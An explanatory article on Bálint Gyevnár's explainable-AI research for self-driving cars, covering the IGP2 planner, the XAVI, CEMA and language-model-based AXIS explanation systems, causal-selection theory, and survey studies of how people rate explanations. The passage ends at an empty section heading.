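# Bálint Gyevnár's research on explaining the decisions of autonomous vehicles

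## What has to be explained when a self-driving car acts

Explainable AI (XAI) is the study of how to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Bálint Gyevnár worked in this field for his doctorate at the University of Edinburgh, studying how an autonomous vehicle that shares the road with others could usefully explain its actions to a lay passenger. He began the doctorate in 2021 with three supervisors, whose fields he described in AIhub's *Interview with Bálint Gyevnár* (2024): Stefano Albrecht works on reinforcement learning and systems of several interacting agents, Chris Lucas is a cognitive scientist who studies how people explain the world, and Shay Cohen works on natural language processing. The Cohort, Cohen's research group, lists him among its former students from 2026.

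### One lane change, two right answers

Much of the research uses the same driving scenario, called S1. A self-driving car is heading straight on in the right-hand lane of a two-lane road and approaching a junction. Another car cuts in ahead of it from the left lane and begins to slow down for a right turn. The self-driving car moves into the left lane to get past, and the passenger, who did not expect this, asks why. The vehicle whose decision needs explaining, here the self-driving car, is usually called the ego vehicle.

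*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnár, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives two explanations for a lane change, both generated by the system it introduces. The first is that the ego vehicle changed lanes to reach its goal sooner. The second is that changing lanes was faster because the other car was slower and still decelerating.

Both answers are correct, and both are needed. The first gives the purpose of the move, and would be false if the car's software gave no weight to arrival time. The second gives what triggered the move, and would be false if the other car had held its speed. With the same purpose, the ego vehicle would have stayed in its lane on an empty road, and the slow car would have mattered much less if the ego vehicle had also been turning right.

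Gyevnár, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, sort explanations of a car's actions by explanatory mode, the kind of answer each one gives. A teleological explanation cites a goal or purpose, such as "the car changed lanes to arrive sooner." A mechanistic explanation cites what led to the action, such as "the car changed lanes because the one ahead slowed down." A counterfactual explanation describes what would have happened if something had been different, such as "if the car ahead had kept its speed, the self-driving car would have stayed in its lane." A descriptive explanation only restates what anybody could see, such as "the car changed lanes because it moved over to the left." Strictly speaking, such a statement explains nothing, but the scheme includes this mode because people often offer such statements as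 explanations.

Many researchers use "causal" only for the mechanistic mode, while in ordinary speech any reason can be a cause. The 2024 paper took its modes from Aristotle's list, leaving out the material and formal ones because they stay constant in traffic. Counterfactual explanations come in two easily confused forms. One changes the cause, as in "If the other car had kept its speed, we would have stayed in lane", and the other changes the action, as in "If we had stayed in lane, we would have arrived later", which also implies the action's purpose.

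Most XAI methods trace a path from input to output, so their explanations are mechanistic at best and often only rank the input features. In the AIhub interview, Gyevnár gives the mock example of a car that changed lanes because features X, Y and Z had importances of 5.2, −3.5 and 15.6. A complicated system would have thousands of features, and a passenger would not learn from the list how any of them affected the decision. People tend to explain each other's behaviour in terms of goals, with some justification, since a goal can lead to the same outcome even when circumstances change. Someone who intends to drive home will get home even if the usual road is closed.

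### How the car decides

In Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning (IGP2), the planner that Gyevnár works with, a car's purpose is part of a sum that the software tries to maximise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2022) describes the partnership between Albrecht's group and the British company Five AI that produced IGP2. Gyevnár's CV lists a 2020 internship at the company, during which he worked on the planner.

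IGP2 builds its plans from manoeuvres (following the lane, changing lane, turning, giving way and stopping) rather than searching over steering angles and pedal positions. Common sequences of manoeuvres form macro actions such as Continue, Change-left, Exit-right and Stop. Exit-right, for instance, consists of following the lane up to the junction, giving way there, and turning. Each macro action covers a long stretch of driving, so a plan usually needs no more than four, which keeps the search small.

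Before the software can choose a plan, it needs to predict what other drivers will do. *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues, 2020) assumes that every vehicle is heading for one of a finite set of possible goals and follows a plan made from a fixed library of manoeuvres. To infer a car's goal, the software runs planning in reverse. For each possible goal, it works out how a rational driver would drive and compares this with what the car has done so far. A goal gets a low probability if the observed motion would be a wasteful way to reach it. In S1, a driver going straight on would have no reason to slow down, but one about to turn right would, so the right turn becomes the likely goal. The inference depends on the assumption that drivers are rational, so the software would presumably draw the same conclusion about a driver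 who slowed down to look at a phone.

The planning itself uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique that tries out many possible futures in simulation and keeps score. Gyevnár, Tamborski and colleagues (2022), in *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language*, describe one round of it as follows:

1. The software draws a goal and a trajectory for every other vehicle, using the probabilities from the prediction step, and holds them fixed.
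2. It picks a macro action for the ego vehicle, simulates it, picks the next one, and carries on until the ego vehicle reaches its goal, crashes or runs into the depth limit.
3. It computes the reward for that future and passes it back along the chain of macro actions, updating a running score for each of them. The scores guide the choices in later rounds.

After a set number of rounds, the best-scoring sequence becomes the plan. The reward is a weighted sum of components that include time to reach the goal, acceleration, collisions, and whether the ego vehicle reached its goal. In the 2022 paper, the reward also includes jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) and the curvature of the path. If a simulation ends in a collision, it earns no reward for the other components. In S1, the ego vehicle's only "reason" for moving left is that the futures in which it does so end sooner than those in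 which it stays behind the turning car.

Every goal probability and simulated future in IGP2 can be inspected, which is far from true of a neural network. But only an expert can read a search tree, so a passenger needs a person or a program to pick out the part that matters.

### Choosing one cause among many

Gyevnár relies on the counterfactual theory of causation, which the philosopher David Lewis set out in 1973. Roughly, C caused E if E would not have happened without C, with other factors playing out as they did. In this sense, the other car's slowing down caused the lane change if the self-driving car would have stayed in its lane had the other car kept its speed.

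*Counterfactual Simulation in Causal Cognition*, a review of the psychology, notes that some scholars think an account of causation can do without counterfactuals, and that others think people's causal and counterfactual judgments can differ. A more immediate problem for someone who wants to build explanations is that the counterfactual theory counts too many things as causes. The car would not have changed lanes if there had been no left lane, if there had been no road, or if the passenger had stayed at home, but none of these facts belongs in an answer to why it did.

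Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, study how people choose which one or two of an event's many causes to mention, a problem called causal selection. In their example, a forest fire needed both lightning and oxygen, but people blame the lightning. Their Counterfactual Effect Size Model assumes that people imagine alternative worlds fairly similar to the actual one and judge the strength of a cause by how closely it varies with the outcome across those worlds.

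Some invented numbers make the idea concrete. Suppose that lightning strikes in 20% of the worlds a person imagines, that there is enough oxygen in 95% of them, that the two are independent, and that fire breaks out exactly when both are present, which is in 19%. For yes-or-no variables the correlation between a cause C and an effect E is

r = [P(C and E) − P(C)·P(E)] / √[P(C)·(1 − P(C))·P(E)·(1 − P(E))]

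This gives about 0.97 for lightning and 0.11 for oxygen. The two are equally necessary for the fire, but oxygen is nearly always present, so its presence barely distinguishes worlds with fire from worlds without it. The left lane in S1 is like the oxygen, while the other car's braking is like the lightning because it happens in only some imaginable versions of the scene.

The model fits people's judgments well, but how people reach those judgments is less settled. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) asked people to imagine alternatives and select causes in a realistic situation with probabilistic causal links. A new model, the Exogenous Sampler, did as well as the leading models and also specified the mental steps behind the judgments. The experiment also revealed a failure that all the models shared. For Gyevnár's purpose, the mental steps may matter less than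 the ranking, since a computer with a traffic simulator can generate the alternatives directly.

This approach also lets him avoid the structural causal model, the more common tool for causal explanation in AI. Such a model lists a system's variables and gives an equation that fixes each one's value from its direct causes. Drawn as a graph, it has an arrow from every cause to its effects. Gyevnár, Wang and colleagues see three difficulties with using one for traffic. It is hard to include every influence of states, actions and rewards while keeping the model understandable to an end user. The graph may grow too large to handle, and it goes out of date as traffic changes. In S1, the other car has little effect on the ego vehicle while driving in the left lane, a large effect once it has cut in, and little again a few seconds later, when the ego vehicle has moved over. Someone would have to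 redraw the arrows each time, for every nearby car. For these reasons, earlier researchers had used structural causal models only in simpler settings with a single agent.

### XAVI, the first attempt

Gyevnár (2024), in *Building Trustworthy Human-Centric Autonomous Systems Via Explanations*, divides his doctoral work into three tasks: finding the causes behind a decision, explaining them in a way that addresses the user's concern, and measuring how the explanation affects prospective users' trust. The aim is calibrated trust, which means that people know when to rely on the vehicle and when not to. He conceded at the time that he had mostly dealt with the first task. A later paper, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues' *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, adds language models to the process.

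His first system dates from 2022, before he had found the Counterfactual Effect Size Model. Its name is XAVI, for eXplainable Autonomous Vehicle Intelligence, and the blog post *Cars that Explain* sketches the ambition behind it: a car that a commuter could question about an abrupt stop or an unfamiliar route, and argue with over the answer. The working version was much more modest. It takes the record of one finished IGP2 planning run and turns it into a Bayesian network, a graph of random variables in which the probability of each depends on the ones that feed into it. The order follows the planner: the other vehicles' goals (G), their trajectories (S), the ego vehicle's macro actions (A), the reward components (R) and the outcome (O), such as arrival or collision. The probability of a complete course of events is then

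P(G) · P(S | G) · P(A | S) · P(R | A) · P(O | R)

The probabilities come from counts in the search run. If the search chose a macro action 40 times at some point in the tree, and 30 of those choices were Change-left, then Change-left has a probability of 0.75 there.

The passenger asks about an alternative action, such as going straight on. XAVI computes the most likely outcome of that action and how much it would have changed each reward component, listing the largest difference first. To find the causes, it fixes one other vehicle's goal and trajectory and measures how much this shifts the probabilities of the ego vehicle's macro actions. The smallest shift ranks highest, on the reasoning that the plan already takes the other vehicles' likely behaviour into account. A small grammar then puts the results into a sentence of the form "if the ego vehicle had done X, Y would have happened, because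 another vehicle did Z".

XAVI's measure for causes fails when IGP2 predicts only one goal and one trajectory for a vehicle. Fixing them then changes nothing, so the measure cannot show whether that vehicle affected the decision. This is a problem because a driver whose intentions are obvious may be exactly the one the passenger should hear about. Gyevnár, Tamborski and colleagues mention a more robust method, removing the vehicle and running the planner again, but they expected it to take a lot of computation.

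They tested XAVI in a driving simulator on two scenarios, S1 and S2, with ten runs of each from slightly different starting positions and speeds. In S2, the ego vehicle turns right at a junction, pulling out while a car on the priority road has stopped to give way. They compared XAVI's explanations with those published with IGP2, a paper Gyevnár and Albrecht had co-written, and no passengers took part. The test could therefore show whether the explanations matched the designers' reading of the scene, but little about whether they would help anyone.

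For S1 the agreement was good. XAVI explained that going straight on would probably have been slower because vehicle 1 "probably changes right then exits right". It also found a possible collision, absent from the original IGP2 experiments, in runs where the two cars started close together. S2 went less well. One explanation said that if the ego vehicle had turned left, it would have missed its goal because vehicle 1 was likely turning left, when the actual reason was that the goal was to the right. The paper acknowledges that vehicle 1 was not directly responsible for that outcome, but the grammar's template has a slot after "because", which was filled with vehicle 1's behavior.

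The S1 sentences have a subtler fault. XAVI attributes both the late arrival and the collision to the other car changing right and then exiting right. A person would say that the ego vehicle would have been late because the other car was braking for its turn, and would have crashed because the other car cut in suddenly. XAVI cannot make this distinction because its network contains only whole macro actions and does not represent braking or cutting in separately. In *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Systems via Conversations and Explanations* (2024), Gyevnár called these explanations "too high-level". After several failed attempts, he came across Quillien and Lucas's model, which can rank a change in speed as easily as a change of lane.

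## How to compute the causes of a driving decision

Gyevnár's second system, CEMA (Causal Explanations in Multi-Agent systems), implements Quillien and Lucas's model of causal selection. While XAVI worked from the record of a single planning run, CEMA goes back to a moment before the decision, simulates many ways the traffic could have continued, and looks for factors that tend to accompany the decision. It needs only a probabilistic model that can simulate how traffic unfolds, not a causal graph.

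### From a question to a hundred worlds

CEMA needs a passenger's question in a form that a computer can match against a recording, so Gyevnar and colleagues coded each question by hand. They specified its type (why, what if or what), the vehicle concerned, the tense, the actions and whether the question is negated. The software discards the time steps that do not fit the tense, groups the rest by action, and picks the matching group nearest to the present. That group starts at time u, when the queried action begins. For a question about the future, the software first appends its most likely prediction to the recording.

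CEMA then rolls the scene back to a time τ, no later than u, so that the queried action has not happened yet. From there it simulates K worlds and records for each one whether the action occurred (y = 1) or not (y = 0), along with the ego vehicle's score on each component of IGP2's reward.

Sampling straight from IGP2's predictions would bring back XAVI's trouble with obvious drivers. If IGP2 is certain that vehicle 1 will turn right, it turns right in every world and there is nothing to compare. CEMA therefore raises the small probabilities. If a vehicle has d options with probabilities θᵢ, the new probabilities are

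φᵢ = (θᵢ + α) / (1 + dα)

The experiments used α = 0.1. If two options have probabilities of 1 and 0, this raises the second to 0.1/1.2, or about 8%, so vehicle 1 does something else in roughly eight of every hundred worlds.

### Purposes and mechanisms

To find the purpose of an action, CEMA takes the mean of each reward component over the worlds with the action and subtracts the mean over the worlds without it:

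difference in component j = mean(rⱼ | y = 1) − mean(rⱼ | y = 0)

The component with the largest absolute difference comes first in the explanation.

To find mechanisms, CEMA describes each vehicle's driving with yes-or-no features. They record whether it accelerates, decelerates or holds its speed, whether it is faster or slower than the ego vehicle, whether it stops, and which manoeuvre and macro action take up most of the time. A logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, then predicts the queried action from these features:

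P(y = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ))

Each x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. A large positive weight w means the action is much more likely in worlds with that feature. CEMA ranks the causes by their weights.

CEMA sets τ to u when it calculates purposes, because the rewards depend only on what the ego vehicle does from then on. For mechanisms, it sets τ earlier, to the start of the ego vehicle's previous action. In S1, vehicle 1 cuts in before the ego vehicle moves left. If the simulations started at u, they would all begin after vehicle 1 had cut in, and because the cut-in would not vary between them, it could not correlate with anything. Starting one action earlier produces some simulations in which vehicle 1 stays in its own lane.

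The speed features are averages, so using the longer stretch of driving can hide causes. Vehicle 1 is faster than the ego vehicle while it cuts in and slower afterwards, so their average speeds over the whole stretch might be equal, and the two causes would cancel out. CEMA avoids this by splitting each simulated trajectory at u and fitting a separate regression to each part. In S1, the regression for the part before u identifies the faster car cutting in, and the regression for the part after u identifies its deceleration for the right turn, two causes that XAVI could not separate.

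CEMA uses SimpleNLG, a rule-based text generator, to put the highest-ranked causes into sentences. It produced its two explanations of the lane change this way, one based on the goal and the other on the slower car.

### Ten invented worlds

To illustrate the arithmetic with invented numbers, suppose CEMA simulated only ten worlds for S1, and that these worlds included a third car that did not affect the decision.

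| | Ego vehicle changes lanes | Ego vehicle stays in lane |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 slows down | 5 worlds | 1 world |
| Vehicle 1 keeps its speed | 1 world | 3 worlds |
| Third car speeds up | 3 worlds | 2 worlds |
| Third car keeps its speed | 3 worlds | 2 worlds |
| Mean time to goal | 14 s | 19 s |

Vehicle 1 slows down in six worlds, the ego vehicle changes lanes in six, and both happen in five. The correlation formula from the forest fire example gives

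r = (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.6) / √(0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.14 / 0.24 ≈ 0.58

For the third car, the numerator is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0. A logistic regression leads to the same conclusion on a different scale. The odds of a lane change are 5 to 1 when vehicle 1 slows down and 1 to 3 when it does not. The ratio of these odds is 15, so if the only feature were whether vehicle 1 slows down, its weight would be ln 15, or about 2.7. The third car on its own would get a weight of 0.

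The difference in time to goal is 14 − 19 = −5 seconds. The passenger would hear that the lane change saves time and, on asking why, that vehicle 1 is slowing down. (The example uses one set of worlds for both answers. CEMA simulates two, because of the different starting points.)

### How well it worked in simulation

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA with K = 100 on S1, S2 and two more scenarios. In S3, the ego vehicle enters a roundabout without giving way because it infers from another car's lane change that the other car is about to leave. In S4, vehicle 3 stops short of a queue, and the ego vehicle merges into the gap.

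In all four scenarios, CEMA's main causes agreed with the expert explanations published with IGP2. In S4, it ranked vehicle 3's stopping highest, but it also correctly identified a cause few passengers would think of, the stationary car at the head of the queue. If that car had moved, the queue would have moved too, and vehicle 3 could not have let the ego vehicle in.

Like XAVI's test, this one used the designers' own interpretation of the scenes as the standard. It assessed agreement by comparing the two sets of explanations side by side, without a score.

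The next test added irrelevant traffic. With two extra lanes and 20 vehicles, S1 had 180 features, most of which had no influence on the ego vehicle. CEMA still found the same main causes, both there and in S2 and S4 with 16 vehicles each. The test left out the roundabout, which had no room for the extra vehicles. I think this is the most impressive computational result, because a hundred worlds is not much data for 180 features. Even if none of the features mattered, about nine would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

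CEMA also identified the right causes from fewer simulations. The team drew random subsets of between 5 and 100 worlds, fifty times for each size, and even the small ones were enough. They then made the predictions about other drivers worse by raising α in steps to about 32, but the weights hardly changed. At that level, if a driver has two options and IGP2 considers them certain to turn right, they do so in only 51% of worlds.

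This stability helps engineers whose prediction software is mediocre, but it doesn't fit well with the psychology. In Quillien and Lucas's model, the strength of a cause depends on how often it occurs, which is why lightning ranks above oxygen as the cause of a fire. A plain regression weight measures how the odds of the action differ with and without a feature, regardless of how rare either case is. Penalising large weights, a common practice, restores some of the dependence on frequency. Part of CEMA's stability may therefore come from replacing correlation with regression, and its ranking could differ from a person's when one cause is routine and another is unusual.

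### When a correlation deserves a "because"

In everyday data, two things can be correlated because a third causes both. CEMA has an advantage because its data come from simulations in which IGP2 draws the other vehicles' trajectories at random and holds them fixed, so vehicle 1 cannot react to the ego vehicle. If vehicle 1's braking is correlated with the ego vehicle's lane change across many simulations, the braking must influence the lane change, unless the correlation is due to chance. This is much like an experiment with random assignment, so saying that the ego vehicle changed lanes because vehicle 1 braked seems justified to me.

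The justification does not hold for every simulator. Gyevnar and colleagues present CEMA as suitable for any probabilistic model of traffic, including trained policies under which all the vehicles may react to each other. With such a policy, if the ego vehicle pulls out in front of another car and that car brakes in response, CEMA could list the braking as a cause of the ego vehicle's decision to pull out.

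Even with IGP2, the relative speed features are a problem because they include the ego vehicle's own motion. Suppose vehicle 1 drives at 8 m/s in every world, and the ego vehicle drives at 10 m/s if it moves to the free lane and 8 m/s if it stays behind. "Vehicle 1 is slower than us" is then true in exactly the worlds where the ego vehicle changes lanes, but only because the lane change causes the difference in speed. This can happen in the slice after u, but not in the slice before, when the ego vehicle has not yet changed lanes. Vehicle 1's own deceleration is safer to cite as a cause.

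The calculation for purposes has its own weakness. Gyevnar and colleagues borrow the subtraction of means from randomised trials, where chance decides who gets the treatment, but here the planner decides whether to change lanes and may do so in response to the traffic. Suppose the ego vehicle changes lanes whenever vehicle 1 slows down, and arrives after 16 seconds, but otherwise stays in lane and arrives after 14. CEMA would conclude that changing lanes adds two seconds, even if it was the faster choice every time the planner made it. Starting the simulations at u makes this error less likely, because vehicle 1 has already cut in and begun to slow down by then. CEMA's answers were also correct in the four scenarios. A cleaner solution would be to simulate each world twice, identical except that the ego vehicle is forced to change lanes in one run and to stay in lane in the other.

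Ranking the rewards by absolute size also works only if their units are comparable. A saving of 5 seconds outranks a change of 0.5 m/s² in acceleration, but the same saving written as 0.08 minutes does not. Multiplying each component by the planner's own weight for it before comparing would solve this, because the ranking would then show what contributed most to the total. CEMA's general definition leaves this step to whoever sets up the reward vector. The sign of each difference matters too, because if the largest one were an increase in sideways acceleration, it would be a drawback of the lane change rather than its purpose.

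### What CEMA needs from its user

The questions are coded by hand on the assumption that it is clear which action the passenger means and when it happened, but real questions are often vague. Someone also has to choose the features, and CEMA can't cite a cause that has no feature. For example, the driving features don't include indicator lights, so CEMA can't answer "because it was signalling".

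The tests used only IGP2, a transparent planner whose manoeuvres and reward components already have names. CEMA needs a probabilistic model of how the whole scene unfolds, including the ego vehicle's choices, but it does not need access to the planner's internals. If the model behaves differently from the real car, the explanation will describe the model rather than the car. In their later work, Gyevnár and colleagues acknowledge that such a model is not always easy to obtain.

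In *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles*, Howard, Hawes and Kunze (2025) of Oxford present an independent method that does not require known rewards. It estimates a driver's priorities from a single decision, then compares the driver's best plan in the observed world with the best plan in a world where another driver had not acted. In tests on recordings of real traffic, it was competitive with earlier methods, although in one failure case it detected a likely interaction using plans in which a car veered off the road.

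### AXIS, with a language model asking the questions

AXIS (Agentic eXplanations via Interrogative Simulation) dates from 2025 and replaces both the hand-coded questions and the regression with a language model. The model receives the passenger's question in plain English, along with a written description of what the vehicles did. It then has up to ten rounds in which to query a driving simulator based on IGP2, using four commands:

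- *add* puts a new vehicle on the road, with a given start and goal.
- *remove* takes a vehicle out of the scene.
- *whatif* makes a vehicle carry out a chosen manoeuvre from a chosen time.
- *what* looks up what a vehicle was doing at a given time.

After each query, the software turns the result into text and the language model writes a provisional explanation. When the model has enough information or runs out of rounds, it writes a final one. In S1, it might remove vehicle 1 and find that the ego vehicle stays in lane, then put vehicle 1 back, force the ego vehicle to stay in lane, and find that it has to slow down. CEMA lacks these forced comparisons. However, AXIS computes no weights, so the language model chooses which causes to mention.

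Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on 22 questions across ten scenarios. As a baseline, each model also answered without the simulator. Another model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, judged the explanations. It scored each one's correctness from 1 to 5 against an expert description, and used the explanation to predict the vehicle's goal and next action, choosing each from four options.

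| Model, without → with AXIS | Correctness | Goal prediction | Action prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 0.45 → 0.64 | 0.27 → 0.64 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 0.55 → 0.68 | 0.59 → 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.59 → 0.50 |

Correctness improved for all five models and goal prediction improved for four, while action prediction improved for two and worsened for three. The standard errors are large, at 0.22 to 0.34 for correctness and about 0.1 for the predictions. GPT-4.1's improvement in goal prediction amounts to three more right answers out of 22.

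The comparison also favours AXIS because its scores come from whichever round the judge rated best, whereas the baseline had one attempt. In their appendix, Gyevnár and colleagues give results for each scenario averaged over all rounds. With the unweighted mean of those results, o4-mini's gain in correctness falls from 0.64 to about 0.2, and DeepSeek-R1's gain of 0.27 becomes a loss of about 0.1. This mean slightly understates AXIS's performance, because explanations from the early rounds are based on less information. The fairest figure would be the score of the final explanation, which is the one a passenger would get.

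A later version, published in May 2026, reports the same scores but describes the failures in more detail. Two scenarios include a driver who behaves irrationally, which the language models mostly ignored. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that the models assumed everyone follows the rules, since they never proposed simulating someone who broke them. The models also did badly with vehicles hidden from view. All five are now well behind the state of the art, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, and a newer model might well propose simulating a reckless driver. The 2026 version still lists a test with human participants as future work.

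## How to test explanations on people

An explanation can give the right causes without helping a passenger, so it has to be tested on people. Gyevnár and his co-authors have done this in two surveys, one comparing CEMA's explanations with those of lay people and the other comparing explanatory modes. Both surveys used the same collection of human explanations, Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions (HEADD).

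### Explanations in people's own words

To build HEADD, Gyevnar and colleagues recruited 54 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies. Each participant watched seven of 14 animated driving scenes, which lasted 5 to 15 seconds and showed the road from above, with the ego vehicle in blue. In one scene, the blue car slows down for a right turn because a building blocks its view, then stops for pedestrians at a crossing. The participants knew the car's destination and answered four prompts about each scene.

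| Prompt | Task | One answer about the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Describe what the car did | "Turned right. Waited for a passenger to pass and then continued driving." |
| Teleological | Explain why it did this rather than something else to reach its goal | "to obey traffic laws and maintain the safety of the pedestrians" |
| Mechanistic | Explain how the scene influenced it | "It was influenced a bit by the zebra crossing." |
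| Counterfactual | Describe changes to the scene that would make it act differently | "The car could have just kept going maybe hitting the people walking." |

Half of the participants read about a "self-driving car" and the other half about a "car". After discarding unusable answers such as "I don't know", the team had 1,347 explanations.

### CEMA's explanations beside human ones

The CEMA survey used only scenarios S1 to S4. For each one, Gyevnar and colleagues chose 25 human explanations from those with the top two quality scores and added five by CEMA. Each of 200 new participants saw two scenarios and, for each, rated ten of the 30 explanations from 1 to 5 on how well they explained the car's actions. About half of the participants saw CEMA's explanations in bold and knew that the car had generated them.

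The paper reports that human explanations scored 0.16 points lower than CEMA's (p = 0.21), and 0.22 lower when CEMA's were not in bold (p < 0.05). The 0.22 appears to be a misreading. The full regression in the appendix takes a CEMA explanation in bold as its baseline, so −0.22 is the drop in CEMA's own score when the bold type is removed. Adding up the coefficients gives these averages for people with no experience of automated driving:

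| | CEMA | Human |
|---|---|---|
| CEMA's explanations in bold | 3.31 | 3.15 |
| CEMA's explanations not in bold | 3.09 | 3.10 |

CEMA was ahead of the human explanations only when people knew which explanations came from the car, and the difference between the two conditions could be due to chance (p = 0.13). When people did not know, the two tied. A tie is a good result for a system that builds its sentences from rules, because the human explanations were picked for their quality. With standard errors of about 0.08, the survey makes a large gap unlikely but can't rule out a small one.

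### Trust, and how much of it to want

The team also asked participants how much they agreed with nine statements about self-driving cars in general. Of the 200 participants, 101 answered before seeing any explanations and 99 afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher in the group that answered afterwards (p < 0.05). Agreement that the cars' decisions are predictable differed most (3.10 before, 3.33 after), while agreement that the cars are reliable was almost the same (2.30 before, 2.32 after).

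Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that CEMA's explanations may increase trust more than lay people's explanations. The survey can't show this because every participant rated a mixture of the two. No group read only one kind or watched the videos without explanations. The higher trust could come from either kind of explanation, or from watching a self-driving car get through two awkward situations without a crash.

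Their suggestion rests on a correlation. Participants who rated CEMA's explanations more highly also trusted self-driving cars more, while their ratings of the human explanations had little relation to their trust. (The published coefficient is 0.35 per point, which implies about 0.23 for someone who gave the human explanations a 3.) But people who already like self-driving cars may also rate a self-driving car's explanations more highly. Half of the participants gave their trust scores before they saw any explanation, so the explanations can't have produced their trust.

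The rise of 0.11 is also less certain than its p-value suggests. The statistical model treats nine answers from each of 200 people as 1,800 independent answers. But someone who finds self-driving cars reliable will probably also want to use one. If each person's answers had an average correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be more than twice the reported 0.05, and about as large as the rise itself.

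Even a well-established rise in trust would not necessarily be good, because Gyevnár aims for calibrated trust, which matches the car's actual reliability, and the survey participants never learned how reliable the car was. Several said they would prefer more cautious driving, and Gyevnár and colleagues note that explanations of efficient but riskier decisions have to overcome this wariness. The wariness is reasonable, though, since in S2 the car pulls out without stopping because it assumes another driver is rational.

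A test of calibration could show people a sound planner and a faulty one, each with its own explanations, and check whether the explanations help people trust the sound one more and the faulty one less. The 2025 survey partly addressed this with a question about whether an explanation helped people judge when to trust the car, but the answers were only people's opinions of their own judgment.

### Which explanatory mode people prefer

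For that survey, Gyevnar and colleagues recruited 382 people to rate the explanations in HEADD, except the answers to the descriptive prompt. Each person watched one scene and rated 13 explanations of it. They judged how much each explanation dealt with the car's goals, the other road users and the road layout, and whether it was satisfying, complete and detailed enough. The scores for satisfaction, completeness and detail were so closely correlated that the team averaged them into one quality score. The survey produced 5,222 sets of ratings for 986 explanations.

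The team had three hypotheses:

- **H1:** Answers to the teleological prompt get better ratings than answers to the counterfactual prompt.
- **H2:** Explanations are more satisfying when people see more purpose in them.
- **H3:** With the same amount of purpose, explanations of an autonomous vehicle are less satisfying than explanations of a human driver.

The results supported H1 and H2 but not H3.

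Quality was 0.09 higher for the teleological prompt and 0.10 higher for the mechanistic prompt than for the counterfactual one. For trust, both differences were about 0.04. The differences in quality are small compared with the variation within each mode. For example, among the teleological answers about the crossing, the one about obeying traffic laws scored 4.8, while "It just followed the directions" scored 2.06. The mechanistic prompt did as well as the teleological one, so this comparison gives no reason to prefer teleological explanations to mechanistic ones.

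The evidence for purposes comes from H2. The team fitted a statistical model that predicted an explanation's quality from the features people saw in it, then removed one feature at a time. They compared the models using the Akaike Information Criterion (AIC), which measures how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. Lower values are better.

| Feature removed | AIC for quality | AIC for trust |
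|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 14,262 | 14,712 |
| Road layout and traffic laws | 14,139 | 14,633 |
| Other road users | 14,108 | 14,577 |

Removing purpose from the statistical model worsened its fit the most, which makes purpose the best predictor of both quality and trust. The effect was similar for all three prompts, so even answers to the counterfactual prompt scored better if they mentioned a goal.

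Each rater judged both how much purpose an explanation contained and how good it was, and a rater who liked an explanation may have been generous on both. The researchers also withheld the car's destination to avoid influencing the raters, so an explanation that mentioned it told them something new, whereas they could already see the other cars. A real passenger usually knows the destination. A stronger test would use two versions of each explanation, identical except that one includes a purpose, and assign them to people at random.

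According to the ratings, people combined at least two modes in 719 of the 986 explanations (73%). Of the 361 plain descriptions, 138 (38%) contained a phrase that the team counted as a sign of purpose, such as "in order to" or "to let". The 38% is only a rough figure because the list also included "have to" and "need to", which can express an obligation instead. CEMA, by contrast, gives purposes and mechanisms in separate answers.

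### Why counterfactual explanations did worse

Earlier experiments had favoured counterfactual explanations. In 2023, the psychologists Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne showed people the decisions of an app that judged whether someone had drunk too much to drive. Some participants read that a person would have been under the limit if they had drunk less, and others that the person was over the limit because they had drunk a lot. Participants found the first, counterfactual explanation more helpful.

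Gyevnar and colleagues attribute the difference to complexity. The app applies simple rules to a few facts, and a counterfactual shows which fact would have changed the result. A self-driving car is so complicated that people may think of it as an agent with goals. A counterfactual that changes the car's action can imply a goal, but the prompt asked for a counterfactual that changes the cause.

The prompt may be a simpler explanation. Participants were asked for changes to the scene, not for a reason, and were told that the car's new actions need not be the best ones. The raters then judged how well the answers explained why the car behaved as it did. "The car could have just kept going maybe hitting the people walking" scored 2.13, perhaps because it was written in response to a different question. Celar and Byrne wrote both versions themselves with the same content, so their comparison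 is a fairer test of the two forms.

Which explanation people prefer may also depend on what they can do with it. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) compared counterfactual and causal explanations of automated devices in smart homes and offices. Its 17 participants preferred counterfactuals when they wanted to fix a problem, and causal explanations when they were short of time. Unlike someone who has drunk too much and can drink less next time, a passenger can't act on a counterfactual about the car ahead keeping its speed.

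Counterfactual answers also differ from answers to contrastive questions, such as "Why did you change lanes instead of staying behind?" Contrastive questions are about the reason for an actual decision, as compared with an alternative. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) generated answers to such questions for software agents that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. He found some evidence that people prefer these shorter answers to full explanations, and that the answers lead to more trust. This is compatible with the HEADD results, because HEADD's teleological prompt was also a contrastive question, about why the car took these actions over different ones.

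### Purposes without minds

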